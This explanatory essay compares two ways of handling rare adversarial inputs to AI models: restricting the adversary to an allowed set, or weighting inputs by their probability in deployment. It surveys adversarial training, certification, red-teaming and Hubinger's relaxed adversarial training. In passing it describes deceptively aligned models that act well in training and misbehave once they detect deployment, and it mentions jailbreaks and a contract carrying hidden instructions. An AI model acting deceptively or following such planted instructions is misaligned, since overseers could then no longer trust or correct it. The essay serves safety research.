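# Rare adversarial inputs: excluding them by constraint or weighting them by their probability in deployment

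## Why rare inputs matter and what has to be decided about them

A rare adversarial input is an input on which an AI model fails badly although it behaves well on almost everything else. Such inputs are called "adversarial" because they are usually found by a person or program searching for them. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run these searches before they release a model and then train the model on what they find. A search can turn up failures on anything from gibberish that no user will ever type to everyday questions, so the developers have to decide which failures count. They can define a set of allowed inputs and require good behaviour on all of them, or they can include every input and weight each one by the probability that it will reach the model in use.

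### Inputs, failures and distributions

Let M be the model, x an input and M(x) the output. For a chatbot, x is the conversation so far and M(x) is the next reply. A test C returns 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not. This notation comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), which gives the example of an AI engineering assistant. In that example, x is a project description, M(x) is the action the assistant suggests, and C returns 1 for any action that would cause large-scale harm.

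Researchers have to choose C, and their choice greatly affects the results. The Alignment Research Center calls behaviour "catastrophic" only if it must never occur in the real world, which includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Most experiments count less severe failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results under three nested definitions, the narrowest covering only harmful replies and the widest also including gibberish. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines failure as extreme consumption of computing resources.

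Inputs have different probabilities in training, testing and deployment. Developers train M on inputs from the training distribution and evaluate it on inputs from the test distribution. The deployment distribution gives the probability of each input once the model is in use. Developers choose the first two distributions, but the third depends on what users do, so developers can only estimate it before release. They can also build a test distribution from past use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this by taking the openings of old, de-identified conversations, having the new model write the next reply, and auditing the result.

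Chance enters a second time when the model replies. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same x can pass the test on one try and fail it on the next. The failure probability ε of a model on a distribution D therefore averages over both the input and the reply:

ε = P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how randomness in a model's replies affects the risk of a harmful one. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details, and used no tricks to get round the models' safety training. Five models answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. An automated judge marked harmful replies. Llama-3.1-8B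 gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once, and at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them over 10,000 answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Some of that rise may come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, those mistakes alone would flag about 63% of the requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests a much lower rate of false alarms, at least on that model's replies, so it is probably still true that many plain requests that look safe on one try occasionally get a harmful reply.

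### Why a low average loss leaves rare failures in place

Training adjusts M to lower its loss, a numerical penalty for bad outputs, averaged over the training distribution. A low average limits how often M can fail. If losses are never negative, the probability of a failure is at most the average loss divided by the smallest loss a failure can have (Markov's inequality). With an average loss of 0.01 and a loss of at least 10 for every failure, at most one input in a thousand can be a failure. That is a poor guarantee for a system with many users, and for this bound to reach one in a billion, the average loss would have to fall to 0.00000001. Language models trained to predict text cannot get near that, because text is not fully predictable and some loss always remains.

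In practice, the average loss limits rare failures even less, because developers compute it on a finite sample. If no input in the sample triggers a failure, that failure adds nothing to the loss and training does nothing to prevent it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) starts from the problem that a model can perform well on average and still produce very bad outputs on very rare inputs.

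Safety training tends to make failures rare without removing them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and that later training and guardrails make them rare. Rare failures are harder to find, and a developer who sees none during testing cannot tell from that alone whether any are left.

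### The arithmetic of scale

If a model fails with probability ε on each query, and the queries are independent, it gets through n queries without a failure with probability (1 − ε)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

Take ε = 10^-6, one failure in a million queries.

| Queries (n) | Expected failures (nε) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
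| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

With a million queries and a one-in-a-million chance of failure on each, the expected number of failures is one, but there is still a 37% chance of none, because some runs have two or more. Angell and colleagues use the same figures and approximate the chance of at least one failure as nε = 1, where n is the number of queries and ε is the chance of failure on each. But nε is the expected number of failures, and it approximates the chance of at least one only when it is well below 1.

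The top and bottom rows of the table roughly describe a developer's situation before and after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg. If a failure occurs about once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about one chance in a thousand of revealing it, but it will occur about a thousand times in every billion queries. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion queries down to 1%, a developer would need ε to be about 10^-11. Replaying real conversations does not solve this problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* observes that OpenAI's simulation loses resolution once events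 become rare enough.

The formula assumes that queries are independent, but people copy prompts from one another, and a program may send the same request thousands of times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* presents its own calculation, query volume times failure probability, as a first approximation that leaves out correlated and adversarial behaviour. Correlation affects the expected count less than it affects the chance of at least one failure. If every query has the same ε, the expected count is nε even when failures cluster. Clustering makes a day with no failures more likely and raises the average number of failures on days that have any.

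### How a rare input becomes a common one

A rare failure can turn up simply because the model receives more queries. It can also turn up because of distribution shift, where the deployment distribution differs from the one on which developers trained or tested the model. Suppose that a certain kind of request made up one training input in a billion, and that a new product feature makes it one query in a thousand. The failures it causes are now a million times more frequent, even though the model hasn't changed. Smaller shifts matter too. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a query could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

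People may also search for the failure deliberately. Chatbot users look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safety training, and the Alignment Research Center notes that they often find some shortly after a release. They do not draw inputs at random, so a tiny ε gives little indication of how long the search will take. Once one person has found a jailbreak, others can copy it.

The most troubling case is a model that chooses the inputs on which it fails. A deceptively aligned model has a different aim from the one it is trained for, but it behaves well in training because it expects that training would otherwise change it. It would look for signs that it is in deployment and act on its real aim only when it found them.

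### Searching for failures, and what a search can establish

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that searches for inputs on which a model fails. In adversarial training, the red team finds an x with C(M(x)) = 1, the developers train M until it no longer fails on that x, and the red team searches again on the changed model. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) proposed this procedure for settings where a single action can be catastrophic. They consider good average performance a sufficient aim in other settings.

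A model may still fail in deployment after a red team has stopped finding failures. Users may reach inputs that nobody considered or search with more resources than the red team had, and a deceptively aligned model may behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training. The Alignment Research Center lists all three as ways for adversarial training to fall short. Wu and Hilton add that protection against one search method carries over poorly to others. Conversely, Jones and colleagues warn that an optimiser can find instances of a behaviour "too rare to ever come up in practice", and developers who train against those spend effort on failures that would never have happened.

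Both problems become clearer if we think of the red team as a distribution over inputs, as the Alignment Research Center suggests. The team's methods generate some inputs often, some rarely and many never, and we can estimate how probable a failure is under that process even if the team has not yet found one. This distribution may differ from the deployment distribution, so the number of failures the team finds is a poor guide to the number users will encounter.

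Developers want a guarantee, which can take two forms. A worst-case guarantee rules out failure on every input in a stated set S: C(M(x)) = 0 for all x in S. If the model samples its replies, an exact zero is seldom realistic, so a practical version would cap the probability of failure on each x. An average-case guarantee bounds the probability of failure when inputs are drawn from a stated distribution D: P(C(M(x)) = 1) ≤ ε. It allows a model to fail every time on a particular input, provided that input is rare enough. A worst-case guarantee forbids this within S but doesn't cover inputs outside S.

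If S contained every possible input, it would be too large to test one input at a time. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The small models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives about 10^94 possible inputs of just twenty tokens. A model would also have to behave well on a great deal of noise that no user will ever send.

### Which failures should count

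Suppose a red team finds two inputs that make a model give dangerous instructions. One is a meaningless string of twenty tokens that works every time. The other is an ordinary request, in words any customer might use, that works once in ten thousand tries. The developers must decide whether to exclude the string, count it equally with the request, or weight it by how likely it is to appear in deployment.

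If they rule out the string, for instance by allowing only readable text, they can concentrate on the request, but they have decided in advance that the string does not matter. If they weight the two inputs equally and compare only their failure rates, the string appears ten thousand times worse. They may then spend their time removing one meaningless string after another while customers keep making the request.

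Counting by likelihood means multiplying the chance of failure on an input by the probability that the input occurs in deployment. Suppose the model receives a billion queries a day and one in 100,000 is the ordinary request. Customers then make that request 10,000 times a day, and the developers should expect about one failure a day. To weight the meaningless twenty-token string, the developers have to guess what people will do with it. If such strings arrived purely at random, this one would have a chance of about one in 10^94 on each query and would never come up. But someone could post it on a forum, a thousand people could paste it into the model that afternoon, and the model would fail a thousand times.

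Paul Christiano raised this problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, when he proposed an adversary that would describe dangerous situations without writing out the exact inputs. His proposal limited which descriptions (or "pseudo-inputs") the adversary could use. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, questioned whether a yes-or-no limit was the right tool and proposed weighting each description by its probability in deployment.

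## Limiting the adversary to an allowed set of inputs

Researchers in image recognition limited the adversary to a set of allowed inputs before Christiano applied the idea to alignment. They had found that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An adversary that could submit any image could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore let the adversary alter each image only slightly, so that the correct label stays the same, and train the classifier to keep its answer under every allowed change.

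### The worst case around each image

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this aim as a single objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an image drawn from the data distribution and y is its correct label. The adversary adds a change δ from the allowed set S to the image, and L is the loss on the altered image. In the team's main experiments, S contains every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε. The adversary picks the most damaging allowed change for each image, and training adjusts θ to make the average of these worst-case losses over images as small as possible.

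Nobody can try every δ, so the adversary searches by projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point in the allowed set around x and computes, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small step α in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and repeats:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y)) )

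Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. For the handwritten digits in MNIST, the team allowed ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and ran 40 steps of size 0.01. For the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, they allowed ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 and ran 7 steps of size 2. They then trained the network on the altered images instead of the originals and repeated the search on the updated network.

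On MNIST, an ordinary network scored 99.2% on untouched digits and 6.4% on digits altered by a single gradient step of size ε. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on untouched digits and 89.3% against the strongest attack the team tried. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on untouched photographs and 45.8% on attacked ones. A network of the same design with ordinary training scored 95.2% on untouched photographs.

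These figures hold only for the chosen ε. Accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply once the adversary could change pixels by slightly more than 0.3. Developers cannot keep raising the limit, because an adversary who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a plain grey square. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on this research, describes a subtler version of the problem, in which a large enough limit lets the search turn a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by deleting part of its loop. The classifier is then scored as wrong for correctly labelling the new digit.

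### From a failed search to a proof

Projected gradient descent finds a large loss, but not necessarily the largest. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported, which is a reason for caution.

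A search gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the set, because the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst example found. A certification method computes an upper bound on that loss. If the upper bound is below the loss that any wrong answer would produce, no allowed change can cause a wrong answer, so developers don't need to worry that a better search would find one.

Computing the worst result exactly is infeasible for large networks because the problem is NP-hard in general, so certification methods compute easier, looser bounds. Methods based on linear programming replace each nonlinear unit in the network with straight-line limits on its output, then find the worst result within those limits. Randomised smoothing has the classifier label many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer, which a small change to the image cannot overturn if the majority is large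 enough. Because the bounds are loose, a method may fail to certify an image that is safe.

A certificate also covers only one image. If developers certify 90% of their test images, they have a proof for each of those images, but 90% is only a statistical estimate of the share of new images that could be certified, and it holds only if the new images resemble the test set.

### Shaping the set with data

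An equal limit on every feature is simple to justify for the pixels of an image but makes little sense for the fields of a credit application, because some fields cannot change and others change together. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual limit on a change δ to the input, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω sets how much of the allowance ε each change uses. Developers can fill in Ω from expert knowledge, for example by forbidding changes to the phone permissions that a malicious app needs in order to work. They can also compute it from correlations in the data, so that changing a customer's age and number of dependants together uses less of the allowance than making an odd combination of the two.

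The team tested this on software that detects malicious PDF files, using an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects in real files. An ordinary detector resisted 11.1% of the attacks, one trained with the equal limit resisted 87.4%, and one trained with the correlation-based limit resisted 92.9%. Most of the gain came from adversarial training itself, and the correlation-based limit added 5.5 percentage points over the equal one. Both adversarially trained detectors scored just under 98% on unaltered files, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary one. The team also adapted linear programming and randomised smoothing to the reshaped sets, so robustness can be proved for non-uniform sets too.

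If the data follow a Gaussian distribution, the correlation-based limit amounts to requiring that a change have some minimum probability. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used probability more directly. It trained a generative model, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and multiplied the predicted probabilities to get a likelihood for the whole image. It then compared a new image with N training images. If T of those are no likelier than the new image, its score is (T + 1)/(N + 1), and a developer can refuse every image that scores below some cutoff. Adversarial images typically had likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary ones. But random noise also lowered the likelihood while reducing accuracy far less, so a cutoff excludes many harmless inputs along with the dangerous ones.

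PixelDefend also repaired suspicious images. It changed each pixel in order to the most likely value within a small range, then passed the result to an unmodified classifier. Song and colleagues reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack rose from 32% to 70%.

An adversary attacking the whole PixelDefend system needs gradients through its repair step, which were hard to compute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) approximated them and cut the accuracy of PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier from a claimed 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra protection.

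Later repair methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the 2018 approximation works much less well on these methods because they change even clean images considerably. But running them takes a lot of computation, so testing them does too. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a thorough re-evaluation that found their early improvements overestimated, and *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts how Lee and Kim defeated a diffusion-based method by Nie and colleagues. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that the repair rarely undoes the adversary's change and more often smooths it into a consistent direction.

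### Describing a situation without writing it out

All these methods need an adversary that can produce a complete input. With Christiano's pseudo-inputs, the adversary only has to describe a situation, so training can cover future situations that nobody can predict in full detail. An overseer, built from a strengthened version of the model, judges whether the model would behave unacceptably there, and training penalises the model if it would. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that "unacceptable" is meant narrowly, so that honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable.

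Christiano set two conditions on the pseudo-inputs. A model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them without too much difficulty, and if it behaves unacceptably on any, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily. Meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet. If the adversary may submit only complete inputs, a good model can pass, but the adversary may never find the dangerous inputs. Looser descriptions of inputs make the search easier, but if they are too loose, every model fails.

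Christiano's framework lets the adversary propose a description such as "an input that contains X". If X is a news report that the national power grid has failed, the adversary can describe this situation without writing the report. A well-behaved model can respond acceptably to any input that contains such a report. If the model would respond badly, the overseer has a chance of noticing.

The framework excludes "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". Because this description includes the failure itself, the overseer would have to judge the model's behavior on such inputs unacceptable, however safe the model is on everything else. An adversary could submit the same description against every model without knowing anything about any of them. The penalty would never fall, and training could not use it to distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous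 one.

Many descriptions fall between these two examples, which are easy to classify. For instance, "an input that persuades the model that its developers are malicious" describes a state of the model, but a real document might cause that state. Christiano's conditions specify what a good rule would achieve, but not the rule itself, and Hubinger doubted that a natural one could be written.

### Redwood's injury classifier

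Christiano also proposed the project that Ziegler and colleagues carried out at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their adversaries had to write complete inputs but could write anything, however far from an existing example. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth, and the team counted it as a failure if the new sentence introduced an injury to any character. They left the story model unchanged and trained a second, smaller model as a classifier to recognise injuries. Whenever the classifier rejected a sentence, the story model generated another.

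The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets, then retrained it on the results of each of three rounds of attack.

| Round | How the team found failures | Snippets added to training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand and saw the classifier's score | 1,492 |
| 2 | GPT-3, an earlier language model, paraphrased the successful snippets | 12,514 |
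| 3 | Contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements | 4,904 |

The team then set the filter to reject any sentence that scored above about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rejected roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, but quality hardly suffered because the story model could always generate another. Raters chose the filtered text over the unfiltered text about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

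The final classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a new sample of 100,033 from the ordinary story distribution. The baseline classifier, which was trained without adversarial examples, also missed two. The strict filter accounts for much of this low failure rate of about one in a thousand, and adversarial training did not measurably change the rate.

Adversarial training made failures harder to find on purpose. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The failures also became milder. One snippet that fooled the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst in a sample of ten that fooled the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died earlier. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves,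 they found more direct injuries than the contractors had, so part of the apparent improvement reflected the contractors' methods.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped to make failures many times rarer. He thought they had made progress against the kinds of attack they trained on, but probably not much against others.

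### Bounding changes to the activations

At up to 44 minutes a failure, people cannot supply adversarial examples on the scale that training large models requires. Latent adversarial training avoids the search for text altogether. A language model converts its input into activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and the adversary changes these numbers directly. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a typical objective:

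min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ < 6 of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]

The prompt x produces activations f(x), and g is the rest of the network. The harmless reply is y and the harmful one is ỹ. A reply has a low loss if the model gives it a high probability, so the adversary tries to make the harmful reply more likely than the harmless one, and training adjusts the model to do the opposite. The adversary takes 16 steps of projected gradient descent and can intervene at the input embedding and three later layers.

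A changed activation resembles a pseudo-input because it describes a state the model might be in without supplying text that would produce that state. Christiano's two conditions apply here too. If δ had no limit, the adversary could push the activations near the output until any model produced harmful text, but if the limit were too small, the adversary could not imitate what a real jailbreak does to the model. The limit of 6 is a compromise, and nobody knows exactly which prompts it corresponds to. Some activations within the limit may be impossible to reach with any text, and some jailbreaks may move the activations beyond it.

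*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) suggests that changes made at the level of activations may last better, because activations represent high-level concepts more abstractly than text does. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) credits the method with strong gains in robustness and with making large-scale adversarial training practical, but finds that the training covers too few kinds of harmful behaviour to protect well against the variety of real jailbreaks. One likely reason is that the objective above requires someone to supply a harmful reply ỹ for every prompt.

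The method also needs more than 150,000 training samples and can make a model much less useful, according to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026). The paper proposes applying the method to abstract personality traits instead. The adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements about itself, and training teaches it to disagree. This gave comparable robustness with about a thousandth of the samples, which suggests that a well-chosen target can matter more than a long list of harms. All these methods still rely on a gradient search, so they provide no certificate even for the activations inside the limit.

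### Whether real attackers stay inside the set

A guarantee proven over a set of inputs holds against every attacker who stays within that set, even one who knows all the model's parameters, so developers do not have to estimate how often anyone will attack. But the guarantee does not cover inputs outside the set, and attackers have no reason to avoid them.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make invisible changes, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises the footage, because the viewers do not mind. Malware authors can write any program that does its job. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes less skill than designing a subtle pattern of stickers and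 works every time. The usual limits on the size of a change are also a poor match for what people can see. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it counts as a large change by the usual measures. More than fifty papers had nonetheless adopted much the same rules for what an attacker may change.

A proof needs a precisely defined set of inputs. The limit "no pixel changes by more than 8" is easy to state and check, whereas nobody can write "any image that a guard would not find suspicious" as constraints in a linear program. Mądry and colleagues accordingly described robustness against well-defined classes of attack as a stepping stone. The need for precision is a good reason to study small sets, but it does not make the proofs relevant to attackers who have easier options. The work on malware by Erdemir and colleagues addresses this problem better, because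 it moves the set closer to what attackers can do and keeps the certificates. However, it relies on a fixed list of measurable features, and free text has no comparable list. The size of an edit to a text is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request and a complete rewording can preserve it.

Training against one kind of attack protects unevenly against others. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against a large single-step attack had no resistance to the multi-step version, even though both attacks used the same allowed set. But their MNIST network, trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, also resisted attacks fairly well when the limit applied to the total change. Redwood's results were similarly mixed, since training on handwritten attacks alone made the tool-assisted ones slower to produce.

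Researchers disagree about how far better training could close these gaps. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would always have odd failures that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano guessed that with enough data and large enough networks, adversarial training would probably work, at least for small changes to images. As some support for Christiano, the essay cites an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues in which small changes designed to fool adversarially trained classifiers also changed what people saw. One commenter objected that adversarial training still requires someone to state what the adversary may do, which no one can do for a superintelligent system free to search every possible situation.

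The maximum over S depends only on the most damaging change, even if attackers would never use it. The CIFAR-10 figures show that ignoring how often attacks occur can lead to more errors overall. If attackers always fool the ordinary network, it labels 95.2% of untouched photographs correctly and none of the attacked ones, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the photographs. Below that share it makes more, although the errors an attacker chooses may do more harm. The min-max objective includes neither the share of attacked images nor the harm each error does, so developers have to get both from another source.

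## Replacing the constraint with a deployment probability

Christiano's framework needs a rule that admits fair descriptions of situations and excludes unfair ones. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger gave two reasons for doing without the rule. If the adversary may use very general descriptions, there may be no natural way to write it. A rule can also only admit or exclude a description, while developers care far more about situations that are likely to arise in deployment than about unlikely ones. Hubinger therefore let the adversary propose anything and weighted each proposal by its probability:

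P(C | deploy) ≈ max over α of P(α | deploy) · P(C | α, deploy)

The left side is the probability that the model fails on an input drawn from the deployment distribution. On the right, α is a pseudo-input, which works as a test that each input passes or fails. P(α | deploy) is the share of deployment inputs that pass the test, and P(C | α, deploy) is the model's failure rate on those inputs. The maximum selects the pseudo-input with the largest product of these two probabilities.

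Weighting also solves the problem with descriptions that mention the failure itself, on which every model fails under a yes-or-no judgement. If α is "an input on which this model fails", the probability of failure given α is 1, but the probability of α is the share of deployment inputs on which the model fails. The product is the model's failure probability in deployment, so a safer model gets a smaller penalty and training can make progress.

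### The adversary, the overseer and the penalty

Both versions of the scheme rely on Amp(M), a strengthened form of the model M. Hubinger mostly thinks of Amp(M) as a person who answers questions with M's help. In Christiano's version, Amp(M) serves as both the adversary that names a pseudo-input and the overseer that judges M on it. The penalty is 1 if the overseer finds M unacceptable and 0 otherwise.

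Hubinger kept the adversary and replaced the yes-or-no judgement with two estimates. Given the adversary's α, the overseer estimates how likely a deployment input is to satisfy α and how likely M is to fail on an input that does. The penalty is the product:

L = P_M(α | deploy) · P_M(C | α, deploy)

The subscript in P_M marks these as the overseer's estimates, which may differ from the true probabilities.

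Since α may be the failure itself, developers could skip the adversary and ask the overseer for P(C | deploy) directly. Hubinger saw two advantages in keeping the adversary. Developers can make it present its case in a form that the overseer can easily check, and they can train it on its own reward. Hubinger suggested rewarding it with the second factor alone, P_M(C | α, deploy). But it makes more sense to reward the whole product, because the second factor alone doesn't favour likely situations and the adversary would drift back towards worst-case search.

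Hubinger also considered making the adversary a separate system that only proves theorems of the form "if α holds, some input makes M fail", with a higher reward for more likely assumptions α. Such a narrow task might give the adversary too little information about the world to learn deceptive behaviour, which would make it easier to trust than M.

### How far the maximum can fall short

By the definition of conditional probability, each product in the formula is a single probability:

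P(α | deploy) · P(C | α, deploy) = P(α and C | deploy)

This is the probability that an input satisfies α and makes the model fail. For any α the adversary picks, it cannot exceed the model's total failure probability, so its maximum over α is a lower bound on that total. The bound is exact when, for some α, the model has zero probability of failing on an input outside α.

A footnote in Hubinger's essay gives a stricter condition, stating that the approximation is exact if and only if some α is true of precisely the inputs on which the model fails. A reader replied in the comments that such an α is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the only available pseudo-input is "any input at all". Its first factor is 1 and its second is the overall failure rate, so the product is exact even though the model handles most inputs well. The reader's corrected condition is that every failing input must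 satisfy the α that achieves the maximum, though this α may also cover harmless inputs.

The largest product can be far below the model's total failure probability when failures have many unrelated causes. Suppose a model has 1,000 failure modes, each with its own pseudo-input and a product of 10^-6, and no pseudo-input covers two of them. The total failure probability is 1,000 × 10^-6 = 10^-3, but the maximum is 10^-6. Developers who used the maximum as their estimate would expect 1,000 failures over a billion queries, when the model would produce about a million.

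Training against the maximum also hides progress in this case. If the developers fix one mode, the total falls from 0.001 to 0.000999, but the penalty does not change until they fix the last one, because each remaining mode still has a product of 10^-6. In practice, fixing one mode would probably help with similar ones, but the penalty would not show that either.

If K pseudo-inputs together cover every failure, the total failure probability is at most the sum of their K products, and so at most K times the largest product. Developers who want to use this bound to guarantee a failure probability below ε would therefore need every product to be below ε/K. This is useful only if they know K and are sure that the pseudo-inputs cover every failure.

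Developers could also let the adversary join descriptions with "or". "Any of these thousand situations" is then a pseudo-input, and its product is the full 10^-3. A broader description never scores lower than a narrower one it contains, so "any input at all" always gets the maximum score. But if the adversary proposes that, the developers learn nothing about where the failures are, and the overseer has to estimate the overall failure rate without help. Developers may therefore still want to restrict the pseudo-inputs, now to get specific descriptions rather than to keep the penalty fair. The resulting lower bound may be further from the true failure rate.

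### Three pseudo-inputs compared

Suppose an adversary proposes three pseudo-inputs for the same chatbot. The first is a specific random string that makes the model fail every time. The second is a date after 2030, on which the model fails once in a million queries. The third is a pasted contract with hidden instructions, which the model follows one time in a hundred. The developers expect about 30% of the model's lifetime queries to arrive after 2030 and one query in 10,000 to include such a contract.

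| Pseudo-input | P(α) | P(C given α) | Product | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific random string | 10^-30 | 1 | 10^-30 | 10^-21 |
| Date after 2030 | 0.3 | 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-7 | 300 |
| Pasted contract with hidden instructions | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 10^-6 | 1,000 |

A worst-case search looks for the highest failure rate, so it ranks the string first, the contract second and the date last. It would probably miss the date, because a tester would need about a million queries dated after 2030 to see one failure. Deployment weighting ranks the contract first and the date a close second, and the string drops out.

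The ranking of the contract and the date could reverse, because their products differ by a factor of only about three, and the overseer could easily be wrong by that much about how often people will paste such contracts in years to come. The ranking also depends on how the developers define deployment. If they mean next month's traffic, a date after 2030 has probability zero, and they would have no reason to prepare for it.

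If the string spread as a jailbreak and made up one query in a million, its product would rise from the lowest to equal the contract's. The overseer's estimate would then have been too low by a factor of 10^24.

A high product also does not show that α causes the failures. If people paste these contracts as often after 2030 as before, the contracts alone will produce one failure per million queries in that period. That is the entire failure rate in the date's row, so the date might have no effect. The developers could test this by fixing the contract problem. If the model still failed after 2030, they would know that the date or something associated with it mattered.

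### Four conditions on the overseer

Christiano thought that the biggest obstacle was building a good adversary. With deployment weighting, as Hubinger acknowledged, much of that difficulty moves to the probability model. An adversary that proposes "an input on which M fails" has done nothing wrong and nothing useful, and the overseer must do all the work. Hubinger listed four conditions for the scheme to succeed, where ε is the highest failure probability the developers will accept:

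1. If the overseer puts a model's failure probability below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a bad model's failure probability is above ε, there is some pseudo-input that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a good model that the overseer confidently puts below ε.

The first three conditions alone would be easy to satisfy. An overseer that always gave a high probability of failure would reject every model, good or bad, and one that always answered "zero" would approve every model. The scheme needs an overseer whose estimates are high for bad models and low for good ones, at whatever ε the developers have chosen. If ε is as small as 10^-11, nobody can check the estimates against a record of past failures.

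To be well calibrated, the overseer must know what counts as unacceptable and estimate both factors well. Estimating P(α | deploy) requires a good model of the deployment distribution. Hubinger saw a danger in this because the overseer is built from M. Training that teaches the overseer more about how deployment differs from training might also teach M, and a deceptive M could use that knowledge to choose when to misbehave. The overseer can still be quite unsure about most pseudo-inputs. Its uncertainty is a problem only if it keeps every estimate at or above the overseer's initial guess about the chance of failure, because then no evidence about the model could lower the penalty.

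Hubinger expected P(C | α, deploy) to be harder to estimate. The overseer often cannot sample inputs that satisfy α, so it has to infer what M would do from M's internal structure. For example, α might require the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factorised. However, the overseer can ignore any α that M has no information about and cannot test for, because such an α should not change M's behaviour. The overseer is a strengthened M, so it should have all the information that M has about α. This argument assumes that strengthening M gives the overseer access to everything inside M, including information that never appears in M's outputs.

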